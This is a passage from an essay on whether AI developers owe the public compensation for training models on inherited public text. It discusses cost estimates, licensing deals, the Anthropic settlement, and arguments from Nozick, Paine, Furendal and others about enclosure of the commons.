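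Other forms of the objection count against equal division but leave open whether the public has a claim to something. Ben and Ann could use the same knowledge, which is a reason to let them keep different amounts, but Ben may still owe something towards the schools that taught them both. Much knowledge comes from abroad, which is a reason to send some of the money there rather than divide it all equally among the citizens of one country.

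The complaint about the nurse's wage and the gap between "undeserved" and "owed to the public" are the least damaging objections. They refute the claim that depending on inherited knowledge cancels a person's title, but they neither refute nor support the weaker claim that nobody's title is exclusive. Even Nozick makes ownership subject to a proviso, and he would have let patents expire early. But a limited title is compatible with very small public claims as well as large ones. Murphy and Nagel, Van Parijs and Steiner all have ways of deciding how much the public should receive, and none of these involves measuring what past generations contributed to output.

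## 2018 to 2026: how much AI models owe to public text

A large part of the knowledge a language model inherits is in a set of text files, so engineers can count the words, leave some out of training and measure the effect. Nobody can measure in this way how much of a nurse's wage comes from germ theory. Since 2018, economists and computer scientists have estimated the text's value at anywhere from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars per model. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers were measuring different things.

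### Data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and others, framed much of the later discussion. It dealt mainly with the data that people leave on platforms such as Facebook. Companies treated this data as capital, a by-product of people's leisure that belongs to whoever collects it. The paper proposed treating it as labour and paying the people who produce it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expected payment to improve the data by giving people a reason to take care over it. They also thought it would give people a new kind of job as AI took over old ones, whereas treating data as capital would leave them to rely on something like a basic income.

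One explanation for why companies paid nothing for data is that an extra record adds almost nothing, just as one more respondent barely improves the accuracy of a survey of 100,000 people. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues replied that extra data can stay valuable in machine learning because it makes harder tasks possible. They attributed the lack of payment more to the buying power of a few large platforms, which they hoped competition, governments or a union of data workers could counter.

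More data did make harder tasks possible, as predicted, but developers of language models took most of their text from people who had no dealings with them. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) lists Wikipedia, millennia's worth of books and billions of Reddit comments among the sources. OpenAI also used the scores that Reddit users give each other's posts to choose web pages for its early GPT models, so people who voted for a link helped to pick the training data. A union could bargain over future posts, but it could not withhold the ones that developers already have.

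### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 large language models (LLMs) released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated what developers would have to spend if they hired people to write the training text from scratch. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 70,000-word novel would then cost $150 and a textbook $642. At that speed their own paper would have taken two hours to write, but they note that it took considerably longer.

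For the cost of training they counted hardware, energy and, where they had figures, staff salaries. The text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with an unusually detailed technical report. The DeepSeek figure is easy to check:

1. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Count each token as a word.
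2. Someone typing 30 words a minute writes 1,800 words an hour. At $3.85 an hour, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a trillion words cost $2.14 billion.
3. The whole text therefore costs about $31.7 billion.
4. DeepSeek priced its final training run at $5.6 million, for 2.8 million hours of processor time at $2 an hour.
5. Dividing $31.7 billion by $5.6 million gives about 5,700, close to the published 6,000.

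This ratio is somewhat too high. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, which brings the cost of the text down to $24 billion and the ratio to about 4,300. DeepSeek's $5.6 million also leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final run. Even if DeepSeek's whole programme cost fifty times as much as the final run, the text would still cost about 85 times as much as the programme. But the assumed wage and typing speed greatly undervalue good writing. The fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce before printing, while Kandpal and Raffel's method values an encyclopaedia of that kind at $86,000.

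Few companies could have paid for the text. Kandpal and Raffel compared what it would have cost ten organisations with their annual revenue, and for three of them the cost exceeded that year's revenue.

The $24 billion is a replacement cost, the expense of producing equivalent text from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel chose this measure because they wanted to know what the writers' labour should have earned. It does not show what a buyer would pay, because a market price depends on what the buyer would lose by going without the text and on what else is for sale. A disused canal would be expensive to dig again, but a haulier who uses the railway would pay nothing for it. The method also ignores quality, so it gives 70,000 words of spam the same value as a novel of that length.

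A developer that had to pay this bill would also buy less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which researchers repeated the same text four times in training and found little loss in quality compared with using fresh text. DeepSeek could therefore have bought a quarter of the words and trained on them four times. That would have saved the roughly $18 billion cost of writing the rest and made the model only slightly worse.

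*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* takes Kandpal and Raffel's result to mean that training text is responsible for most of a model's value, and that the work inside AI companies is incidental by comparison. This treats what the text would cost to produce as a measure of what it contributes. The article also notes that competing developers reuse the same public data, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This is good evidence that they all depend on that data, but if they all have the same text, the text cannot explain why one company's model earns billions and another's earns nothing.

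### Leaving out the copyrighted text

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* quotes a legal filing in which OpenAI said that nobody could build the leading models of the day from uncopyrighted text alone. The best test of that claim so far is *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which Kandpal and Raffel both worked on. Its researchers collected 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The text includes old books, government documents, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and computer code. The researchers used it to train two models called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Each has 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

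The Comma models performed about as well as same-sized Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023 and had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. They did worse on questions about everyday situations, probably because hobby sites and personal blogs rarely have an open licence. In mid-2025, therefore, a developer that used no unlicensed text could match small models that were two years old. OpenAI's filing was about leading models, so this result does not refute it. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more than seven times as much text as the larger Comma model and has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. There may not be enough openly licensed text to train a model of that size well.

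A group of Swiss universities used a looser rule for Apertus, which they released in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of public text, but left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including pages copied before the request. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as the best models whose developers publish their training data. Leaving out text from people who object therefore seems to reduce performance less than leaving out text from everyone who hasn't given permission.

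These results weaken the bargaining position of copyright holders more than they weaken the case that models depend on inherited knowledge. The Comma models were trained without the work of most living novelists and newspapers, but they still depend on writing by dead novelists, scientists, civil servants and volunteers. Their training data would exclude the grandmother's chemistry textbook if it were still in copyright. It would probably include the retired engineer's four thousand answers if he had posted them on Stack Overflow, which publishes its users' answers under a licence that requires credit but no payment.

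The choice of text can matter more than the design of the model. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that used a representative public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained small models with many combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

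This result does not mean writers deserve three times as much credit as engineers, because most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages and much of the gain came from better filtering. In 2019 the filter was based on Reddit users' votes, and by 2025 it was a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. The result may not hold for the largest models, which the article suggests can train on a good deal of poor text without harm.

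### What one person's text adds

If the engineer's answers average 250 words, he has written a million words, which would cost about $2,100 to replace by Kandpal and Raffel's method. To find out what they added to a model, a developer could retrain it without them and measure how much less likely it becomes to give a particular answer. At DeepSeek's price per training run, doing this for each of ten million contributors would cost $56 trillion, about half of what the world produces in a year.

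Researchers therefore use approximations. Each passage in the training data slightly shifts the model's parameters, and some methods estimate whether that shift made a given answer more or less likely. Others compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training, or use Shapley's averaging rule for dividing joint products. These methods can suggest which passages most affected an answer, for example that a reply about a programming error was influenced more by the engineer's writing than by Wikipedia. They do not measure what the reply was worth to the person who asked.

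Kandpal and Raffel conclude that many of these methods are still impractical for large models. Searching for training text that resembles the answer takes less computation, but they do not think it is reliable enough to decide anyone's pay. Resemblance is weak evidence that the model relied on a particular text, because it may have learned the same thing from many other pages.

Even with perfect measurement, the engineer would get credit for almost nothing. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points each time its training text grows tenfold, starting from zero at 10 million words. At 10 trillion words, the text has grown tenfold six times and the score is 60. If ten million people wrote a million words each, removing any one person's text lowers the score by about 0.0000004 points. These ten million losses add up to a little over 4 points, but removing all the text would lower the score by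 60. If each person were paid only for the loss from removing their own text, the payments would therefore cover about 7 percent of what the text contributes.

The same removal test erred in the opposite direction when inherited knowledge and living effort were both indispensable, crediting them with a combined 190 percent of output. The test gives too much credit to contributors who need each other and too little to those who can replace each other. Public text contains both kinds. A thousand people have explained how to balance a chemical equation, so any one explanation can be replaced, but all of them are useless to a model that hasn't also learned English. Shapley's rule would give each of the ten million an equal share of the 60 points, about fourteen times what the removal test gives them, because it also counts the cases where their text is added early, when the model still has a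 lot to learn.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues can therefore be right that data in bulk stays valuable, even though each person has no bargaining power, because a developer loses nothing when a single writer refuses permission. A group has bargaining power only if it includes most of the people who could supply the same knowledge.

### What buyers have paid

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that building a library of books from pirate websites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as the Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covers nearly half a million books,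 at about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees.

Anthropic paid this settlement for pirating the books. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful, so Anthropic settled to avoid the risk of paying much more. If it had bought a copy of each book for $20, it would have spent about $10 million and, under Alsup's ruling, owed nothing further for training on them.

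Licensing fees are closer to an ordinary price, although the parties usually keep the terms secret. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with half going to the author. Reuters reported the same year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

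| Payment | Per thousand words |
|---|---|
| Retyping the text, by Kandpal and Raffel's method | $2.14 |
| Bartz settlement | about $43 |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | about $71 |
| Google's licence from Reddit, one year | about 12 cents |

The figures for books assume 70,000 words per book. The figure for Reddit assumes 30 words for each of the roughly 17 billion posts and comments the site had collected by the end of 2023. These assumptions are crude, but no reasonable change to them would close the 600-fold gap in price per word between HarperCollins books and Reddit.

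Quality probably explains some of this gap, but bargaining power explains more. A publisher can refuse to license a recent book that has no close substitute, and it can sue. Reddit can block the programs that copy its pages, but its users gave the site permission to use whatever they posted. At Reddit's rate, the engineer's million words would earn $120 a year, which would go to the website. Kandpal and Raffel find that most of the people whose writing AI developers use have no deal.

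One proposal is to pay contributors royalties, a percentage of what a model earns, because few developers could afford to pay for everything at the start. Developers could then pay as the model earns money, but someone would still have to divide the royalties among the contributors.

### Practice instead of reading

Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks whose results a program can check. It makes up much of the second stage of training. DeepSeek, for example, started with the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only learned to predict text. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and science and rewarded correct answers, without showing it any solutions worked out by people. The model's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The computing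 for this practice cost a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with $5.6 million for the training on text.

The leading American developers published evidence of the same kind in late 2026. They disclosed their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the second stage does not affect this number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan draws from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The index in that comparison combines many tests of ability.

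| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 is far more capable, so nearly all the difference must come from later training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also predict text almost equally well, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

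The index has no meaningful zero, so dividing 127 by 149 does not show that text is responsible for 85 percent of o3's ability. The comparison shows where the improvement after GPT-4o came from, but not how much of o3's ability depends on what it learned from text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

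That period may have ended. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The measurement is open to doubt because OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is an artefact, while Mowshowitz thinks it is probably real. If it is real, developers are again getting much more out of pretraining. More text, better selection, larger models and better training methods could each have contributed, and OpenAI's figures do not separate them.

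In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from the first stage, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The DeepSeek example fits this view. The model could practise competition mathematics because it had already learned from text what a triangle is and how a proof works, and its researchers had paid nothing for most of that text.

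Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed more. Kaplan is comparing better methods with greater computing power. The comparison doesn't measure how much the models owe to text, so it isn't evidence that engineers deserve more of the credit and writers less.

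The usual measure of algorithmic progress also includes improvements in the training text. It tracks how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same capability as before. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* includes filtering the training data, along with changes to the model's design, among the innovations that produce this reduction. When a developer finds a better way to choose pages from the public web, the measure therefore counts the gain as algorithmic progress.

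Developers also increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Microsoft used it for about half of the first-stage training of Phi-4, a small model from December 2024 that beat the larger GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests, though GPT-4o had written much of its training text. Synthetic data reduces how much human text developers need to copy, but they still depend on human text. GPT-4o had learned from it, and Microsoft's researchers used passages from web pages and books as starting points for the synthetic data. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* leaves open how far synthetic text can extend a limited supply of human text, and calls this a crucial question.

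The change is clearest in what developers now buy. Barber and Denain's *State of RL Envs* cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated offices, websites and programming tasks in which models practise. In the same month, Anthropic was settling the piracy case for $1.5 billion. The builders of these environments are paid and can refuse to sell, unlike the engineer, whose answers were already online.

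Practice without any human examples has worked in board games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI developer DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within hours it was beating the strongest existing chess program. Despite its name, DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before it attempted its first problem. A programmer can write down the rules of chess in a few pages, but a model that drafts contracts or explains diagnoses has to learn what people mean by their words from what they have written.

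## 2023 to 2026: whether AI is a special case

Lawyers also learned what words mean from things other people had written, and nobody charges them for it. If AI developers owe the public more than lawyers do, training a model must differ in some relevant way from learning a profession. Huang and Siddarth looked for such a difference in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked how far the use of public data obliges developers to return some of the value to the people who created the data. They thought this question was more pressing when developers used the data for private profit and against those people's interests.

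Writers have since suggested at least five differences between AI and other industries that live on inherited knowledge:

1. Public text is a direct input to a model, and not only part of its background.
2. Developers use nearly all of it at once.
3. They use it deliberately.
4. The model competes with the people who wrote the text, and may reduce how much people write in future.
5. The gains go to a few firms.

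All five are true of a typical language model, so we have to look at other cases to find out which of them matter. A chemistry graduate learns from thirty textbooks and takes a job at a paint company. An author reads the same thirty textbooks and writes another one. A search engine copies most of the public web, builds an index of it and sells advertising next to the results. One AI developer pays for every word it trains on. Another trains its model first on a modest collection of human text and then mostly on text the model itself has produced.

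| | Direct input | Nearly all at once | Deliberate | Competes with writers | Few firms gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Textbook author | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Typical language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on purchased text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained mostly on its own output | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

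### Using knowledge on purpose

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the fullest recent argument for a public claim, which relies partly on the fact that developers use knowledge deliberately. Their Central Claim is that every person is entitled to some material gain from advanced technology, whoever invented it. Under this claim, people must actually receive goods, services or money, not just an opportunity to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat whether everyone should also have a say in governing the technology as a separate question.

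The Central Claim covers any technology that transforms many parts of life and can do enormous good, so it would include the steam engine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two examples, obstetric forceps and the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. If the Chamberlens wronged the women who died for lack of forceps, the wrong did not come from relying on other people's writing.

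Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make two arguments from the "global tree of knowledge", their name for the social inheritance together with what people are adding to it now. One treats science as a practice that people have kept up for generations for a common purpose. One of its norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, is that people who draw on the pool of knowledge should also add to it. They can usually do this by publishing. But a developer may have good reason not to publish how to build a dangerous model, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that publishing is always enough. They suggest that developers could also spend some of their earnings on the education and health of the people who will carry on the practice.

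The other argument concerns people who contribute today, including teachers, miners and taxpayers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that even weaker claims "require some satisfaction". On this view, a developer that owes an engineer a great deal and a miner very little must still give the miner something. But the miner already receives a wage, and if that wage is unfairly low, a miner who digs copper for toasters has the same complaint, so it is not specific to AI.

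Deliberate use matters because it distinguishes AI developers from the listener in Nozick's example, whose neighbours broadcast over loudspeakers and then demand a day's work in return. The listener receives a passive benefit, which arrives whether or not he wants it. A benefit is active when people choose to engage with something to get value from it. Developers collect public text on an industrial scale and train models on it, so they cannot say the benefit was forced on them.

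This is a good answer to Nozick, but it doesn't single out AI. The graduate also chose to enrol, buy the books and study them for years, and the textbook author read such books to write a competing one. The answer strengthens the inheritance argument in general by implying that everyone who studies for a living owes something. It also leaves open how much they owe. For example, someone who deliberately walks across a common every morning gets an active benefit without leaving the other users worse off.

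Developers might object that they never chose to join the practice of science, since they were born into a world that already had it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the lack of consent mainly raises doubts about forcing people to pay. They say there is much less disagreement about what people who benefit from such a practice owe in fairness.

Using other people's work directly does not make AI developers a special case any more than using it deliberately does. Directness makes a developer's dependence on that work easier to measure than the nurse's, but not more of a wrong. If directness did matter, a developer could escape most of its debt by having one model write the training text for the next. Furendal, a political theorist at Stockholm University, rules this out in a footnote to *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), suggesting that people who own the original data together arguably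 also own the text that models produce from it. But if a debt survives one intermediate step, there is no obvious reason why it should not also survive the few steps between laboratory research on germ theory and the nurse's use of it.

### All of it at once

Furendal's main argument begins with the difficulty of paying people one by one. Some artists have a straightforward case. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter, had for years posted his pictures online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually good training data. When image generators became popular in 2022, users noticed that the generators often imitated him. Furendal thinks a licensing scheme could compensate people like Rutkowski. There is already a market for some data of this kind. Adobe, for example, has paid people for short videos of everyday actions such as opening a door.

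For most other data, Furendal finds two obstacles. First, one person's data is worth almost nothing, and most users of services that help people sell their data earn between $5 and $15 a month. Second, people never properly agreed to the use of their data for training. Programmers had been posting answers on Stack Overflow since 2008, long before most of them had heard of training data. When the company sold access to AI developers and contributors complained, it pointed to its terms of service, but contributors could reasonably reply that they had not known what they were agreeing to.

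Furendal therefore proposes to treat the data as a commons rather than as many small pieces of private property. On this view, developers made something valuable by enclosing what people originally owned together, and they owe compensation for it, much as Paine's landowners owed a ground-rent. People are entitled to compensation as co-owners, so they don't have to show that they wrote anything. The engineer with his four thousand answers and the farmer who has never been online would both have a share.

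Unlike the graduate, developers use nearly everything, and this scale deprives contributors of the ordinary way of getting paid. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative economy, reports the complaint that one training run can take in the work of millions of people, which no publisher or broadcaster has ever done. The thirty authors whose books the graduate learned from were each paid for a copy, because she needed those particular books. None of the ten million writers whose work a developer uses has that bargaining power.

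Search engines have also copied the web without asking since the 1990s and made a fortune, yet few people have said that they owe the public a dividend. The usual defence is that they send readers to the pages they copy, so the writers get something in return. If this defence works, using everything at once does not create a debt by itself, and whether there is one depends on how the copier treats the writers afterwards. Otherwise, search engines have owed the public money for decades, and AI is not the first case.

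A developer that paid for every word it used would have settled the complaints from Rutkowski and the publishers, but it would still be using chemistry that no publisher owns. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* points out that copyrights and patents expire, which suggests that the law lends knowledge to its owners for a time and then returns it to the public. The developer's payments therefore cover only the part that somebody could sell. The same is true of what the graduate paid for her thirty textbooks, so she too owes whatever the developer still owes for the chemistry.

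### Whether anyone has fenced anything in

People who call AI training an enclosure are comparing it with the loss of the English commons, mostly between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had rights to graze animals, grow crops and collect firewood on land that formally belonged to a lord. Wealthy landowners turned this land into private property, closed it off with hedges and ditches, and ended up with most of it. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* calls this theft and describes AI as the tool for a new enclosure of science and culture. It quotes a Microsoft executive who called AI developers' use of other people's work perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". The paper adds that people familiar with the slave trades might disagree.

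An obvious objection to comparing AI training with the enclosure of common land is that text is non-rival. A hedge keeps a villager's cow off the land, but a web page is still there after a developer copies it. Furendal illustrates the objection with companies that build hydroelectric plants on a stream. They own the electricity, but the water flows on for anyone who wants to build another plant. On this view, AI companies have also earned what they produce, since they clean and label the data and pay people to correct the model. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* concedes that in a limited sense the existing commons remain untouched, because the industry builds new things instead of seizing old ones. It still calls this theft, on the ground that common wealth is turning into private gain on an enormous scale. But private gain from something common is not always theft, since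 textbook authors and people who sell fish from the open sea also profit this way.

Furendal replies that the supply of good writing to train on will not stay the same. Until about 2022, the web held an abundance of good writing by people, and developers could collect it almost for free. Now models fill the web with their own text, and may draw readers away from the news sites that paid journalists to write well. Training on other models' output can cause "model collapse", in which errors build up from one generation of models to the next. So later developers will never again get so much good writing for so little, and generative AI may destroy the source of the writing it depends on.

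This reply has held up less well than the rest of Furendal's argument. The text from before 2022 is still available, and the Swiss universities and the Common Pile project collected trillions of words of public text in 2025. Microsoft trained a strong small model on text that was half synthetic, so developers can avoid model collapse if they choose the text carefully. If METR's measurements are right, developers were also getting more out of the first stage of training in 2026 than before. Even if early developers did use up the easy gains, later developers have the clearest complaint. The public loses only indirectly, for example through higher prices because there are fewer competitors.

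A stronger reply starts from the resources needed to keep knowledge available. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this point from the commons scholars Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, who observed in 2007 that although knowledge is non-rival, the systems that store it and the labour that keeps it accurate are not. Any number of people can read a Wikipedia article at once, but its editors have limited time to check it for mistakes.

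Open-source software, Wikipedia and science all need people to decide which contributions to accept, and *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* describes how machine-written submissions are overwhelming them. Programmers who maintain free software face a flood of proposed changes. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable. In biomedicine, more than ten thousand untrustworthy articles appeared in 2025 alone. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) argues more generally that developers treat the commons as inexhaustible, although it takes a great deal of work to maintain.

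Unlike the earlier cases, this one involves a loss, which falls on the editors and maintainers who have to do the extra checking. It gives them a claim that does not depend on who wrote the training text, and the size of the claim depends on what the checking costs. The people who submit the bad articles are partly to blame, but developers can reasonably be asked to help, just as a factory can be asked to help clean up a river where its customers dump its packaging. Neither the graduate nor the textbook author sends Wikipedia ten thousand articles a day, but the customers of a developer that bought all its text might, so the claim could apply to that developer too.

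### Answers that never reach the public

Huang and Siddarth also predicted that people would contribute less to the commons once a model could answer their questions. They might stop visiting the websites the model was trained on, a problem known as the paradox of reuse, or move their work to private services where developers could not copy it.

The evidence that AI shrinks the knowledge commons is so far stronger for Stack Overflow than for Wikipedia. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes research finding that the release of ChatGPT sharply reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow. The same research found that the effects on Wikipedia's readership varied by topic and that editing changed little. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people's contributions fall fastest in subjects where plentiful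 training data makes AI work best. Stack Overflow is a good place to test this because it banned machine-written answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, so most of the remaining posts are probably by people. If the hypothesis is right, the commons shrinks fastest where volunteers had built it up the most.

Fewer questions on public forums are a loss when the problems are new. If a model explains yet again how to reverse a list, it saves the retired engineer some trouble. But when he solved a new problem on a forum, anyone who later had the same problem could find the solution. Those old answers are still public, but when a programmer solves a new problem with a model, the exchange stays between the programmer and the company that runs the model. Keeping these answers private resembles enclosure more closely than the training does, and it is unrelated to where the training text came from.

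As a remedy, Huang and Siddarth proposed that AI companies contribute high-quality data to the commons, including data on how people use their models, with safeguards for privacy. A developer that did this would literally be following the norm of communalism, without having to work out what anybody's text was worth.

Defenders of the companies say that AI already gives knowledge back. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* accepts that models have produced a staggering number of new mathematical results, and considers whether AI companies are like fertilizer companies, whose product makes everybody's land more productive. It answers that scholars, like the old commoners, mostly do not work for profit, whereas the companies hope to make fortunes. This is a weak answer, because a farmer whose harvest doubles is better off whatever the company's motives. A better one is that the benefits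 and burdens fall on different people, since a new theorem helps mathematicians but does nothing for a volunteer editor with another hundred articles to check. The companies can also stop publishing whenever they like, so what they give back is closer to a gift than to repayment of a debt.

### Competing with the people who wrote it

People learn from one another's work all the time without owing anything for it, and *We Are All Creators* (Linares-Pellicer, Izquierdo-Domenech and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. It argues that training captures patterns in the data, and that a model that repeats a passage word for word is usually malfunctioning. Artists have always borrowed each other's styles, which copyright generally does not protect. The paper accepts that models don't learn as people do, since they have no bodies, feelings or experience of life, but argues that these differences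 don't make it wrong for a machine to learn from a book.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that training is wrong in itself, but it has less force against a complaint about what happens afterward. The paint company's graduate can take one job, and over her career she will probably teach some of what she knows to younger colleagues. A model that learned from the same thirty textbooks can do the work of thousands of chemists at once, for little more than the cost of running it. The custom of letting others learn freely from one's work was not designed for a learner that can take every job in the field. People can keep to that custom without losing too much partly because each human learner adds only one competitor, who in time becomes someone to learn from.

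*Dream machine* reports creators' fear that models trained on their unpaid work will replace them, so that a failure to license the work moves wealth from many artists to a few technology companies and their shareholders. In a 2026 survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters, four in five music creators worried about competition from AI-generated music.

Vipra (2024), in *AI automation is enclosure*, extends the complaint to everyone who works with their mind. Vipra supposes, as the AI companies claim, that their models will automate most intellectual work. The companies would then be enclosing what Vipra calls "economically relevant intellectual capacity", or people's ability to earn a living by thinking. These workers would lose the market for their skills, as English villagers lost their pasture. The villagers could at least go to the new factories, but Vipra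 sees no comparable source of jobs this time.

Vipra's standard of compensation is Paine's test that nobody should end up worse off than before civilisation. Since nobody can undo automation, society must at least make sure that it leaves no one worse off. To fund a universal basic income, Vipra proposes a "data rent", a tax on each gigabyte of data that a developer trains on. Developers would owe the tax whether or not they made a profit.

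Vipra acknowledges that this plan has a weakness, because data is only a proxy for what people have lost. A model trained mostly on its own output could put as many people out of work as any other while its developer paid tax on very little human text. A developer could also cut its tax by training on the same text four times, and an experiment that Kandpal and Raffel cite suggests this would do the model little harm. The Swiss universities trained Apertus on about as much text as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, so they would owe about the same tax, however many jobs either model replaced.

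Paine's test is also difficult to apply to AI because his plan combined two ideas. The test is about people who have lost something, but the payments went to everyone, rich and poor, because he thought everyone had owned the earth. Suppose AI costs two translators $20,000 a year each and brings eight other people $10,000 a year each. A tax on half of the gains raises $40,000. If the government pays it all to the translators, neither is worse off than before. If it pays everyone an equal dividend, each person gets $4,000, and each translator is still $16,000 short. The test therefore supports paying the translators, and a basic income needs either the common-ownership argument or a much larger tax.

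Nozick would say the translators have lost nothing they had a right to. They still have their skill, and a seller cannot complain merely because a competitor has arrived. Cars put carriage drivers out of work, and many people would say the government should have helped the drivers, but few would say the carmakers robbed them.

The carriage drivers, however, had taught the carmakers nothing, whereas many translators supplied the translations that models learned from. Suppose a factory owner asks a skilled weaver to show him how she works without telling her why, then uses what he sees to build a loom that replaces her. A rival weaver who worked faster would not have wronged her, but the factory owner got something from her that she would have charged for, or refused, if she had known. This comes closer than anything else about AI to the fault in acquisition that Nozick's theory requires. The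 fault is limited because many people post their work for anyone to use and would not have minded. It also applies only to people who both supplied text and lost work as a result, which may exclude a call-centre worker who is replaced by a model but has never posted any writing.

### A few firms

Defenders of the inheritance argument would worry less about the concentration of AI if its gains spread on their own. Furendal notes that in 2023 companies released 108 foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and universities released 28. The cost of training is a large part of the reason. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent about $900 training the Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models are based on, and about $190 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023.

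Concentration affects how much rent there is to tax, but not whether anyone owes that rent for using public text. The chip maker, for instance, did not need public text to earn its rent. Concentration also predates language models, since the search engine made its owner rich long before it had one.

The argument from the commons also leaves open who should own the models. Furendal argues that if companies have enclosed something that belonged to everyone, they owe fair compensation. A capital grant or a basic income could be enough to pay it, without giving the public a share of ownership.

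Furendal's better reason for some public ownership is political. Rich companies lobby for weak rules, and governments give way to firms that promise jobs and could move elsewhere. If AI companies became powerful enough, they could defeat the taxes and regulations meant to offset their power. A voice in their decisions might then benefit the public more than a share of their profits. This argument would apply equally to a company that had paid for all its training text.

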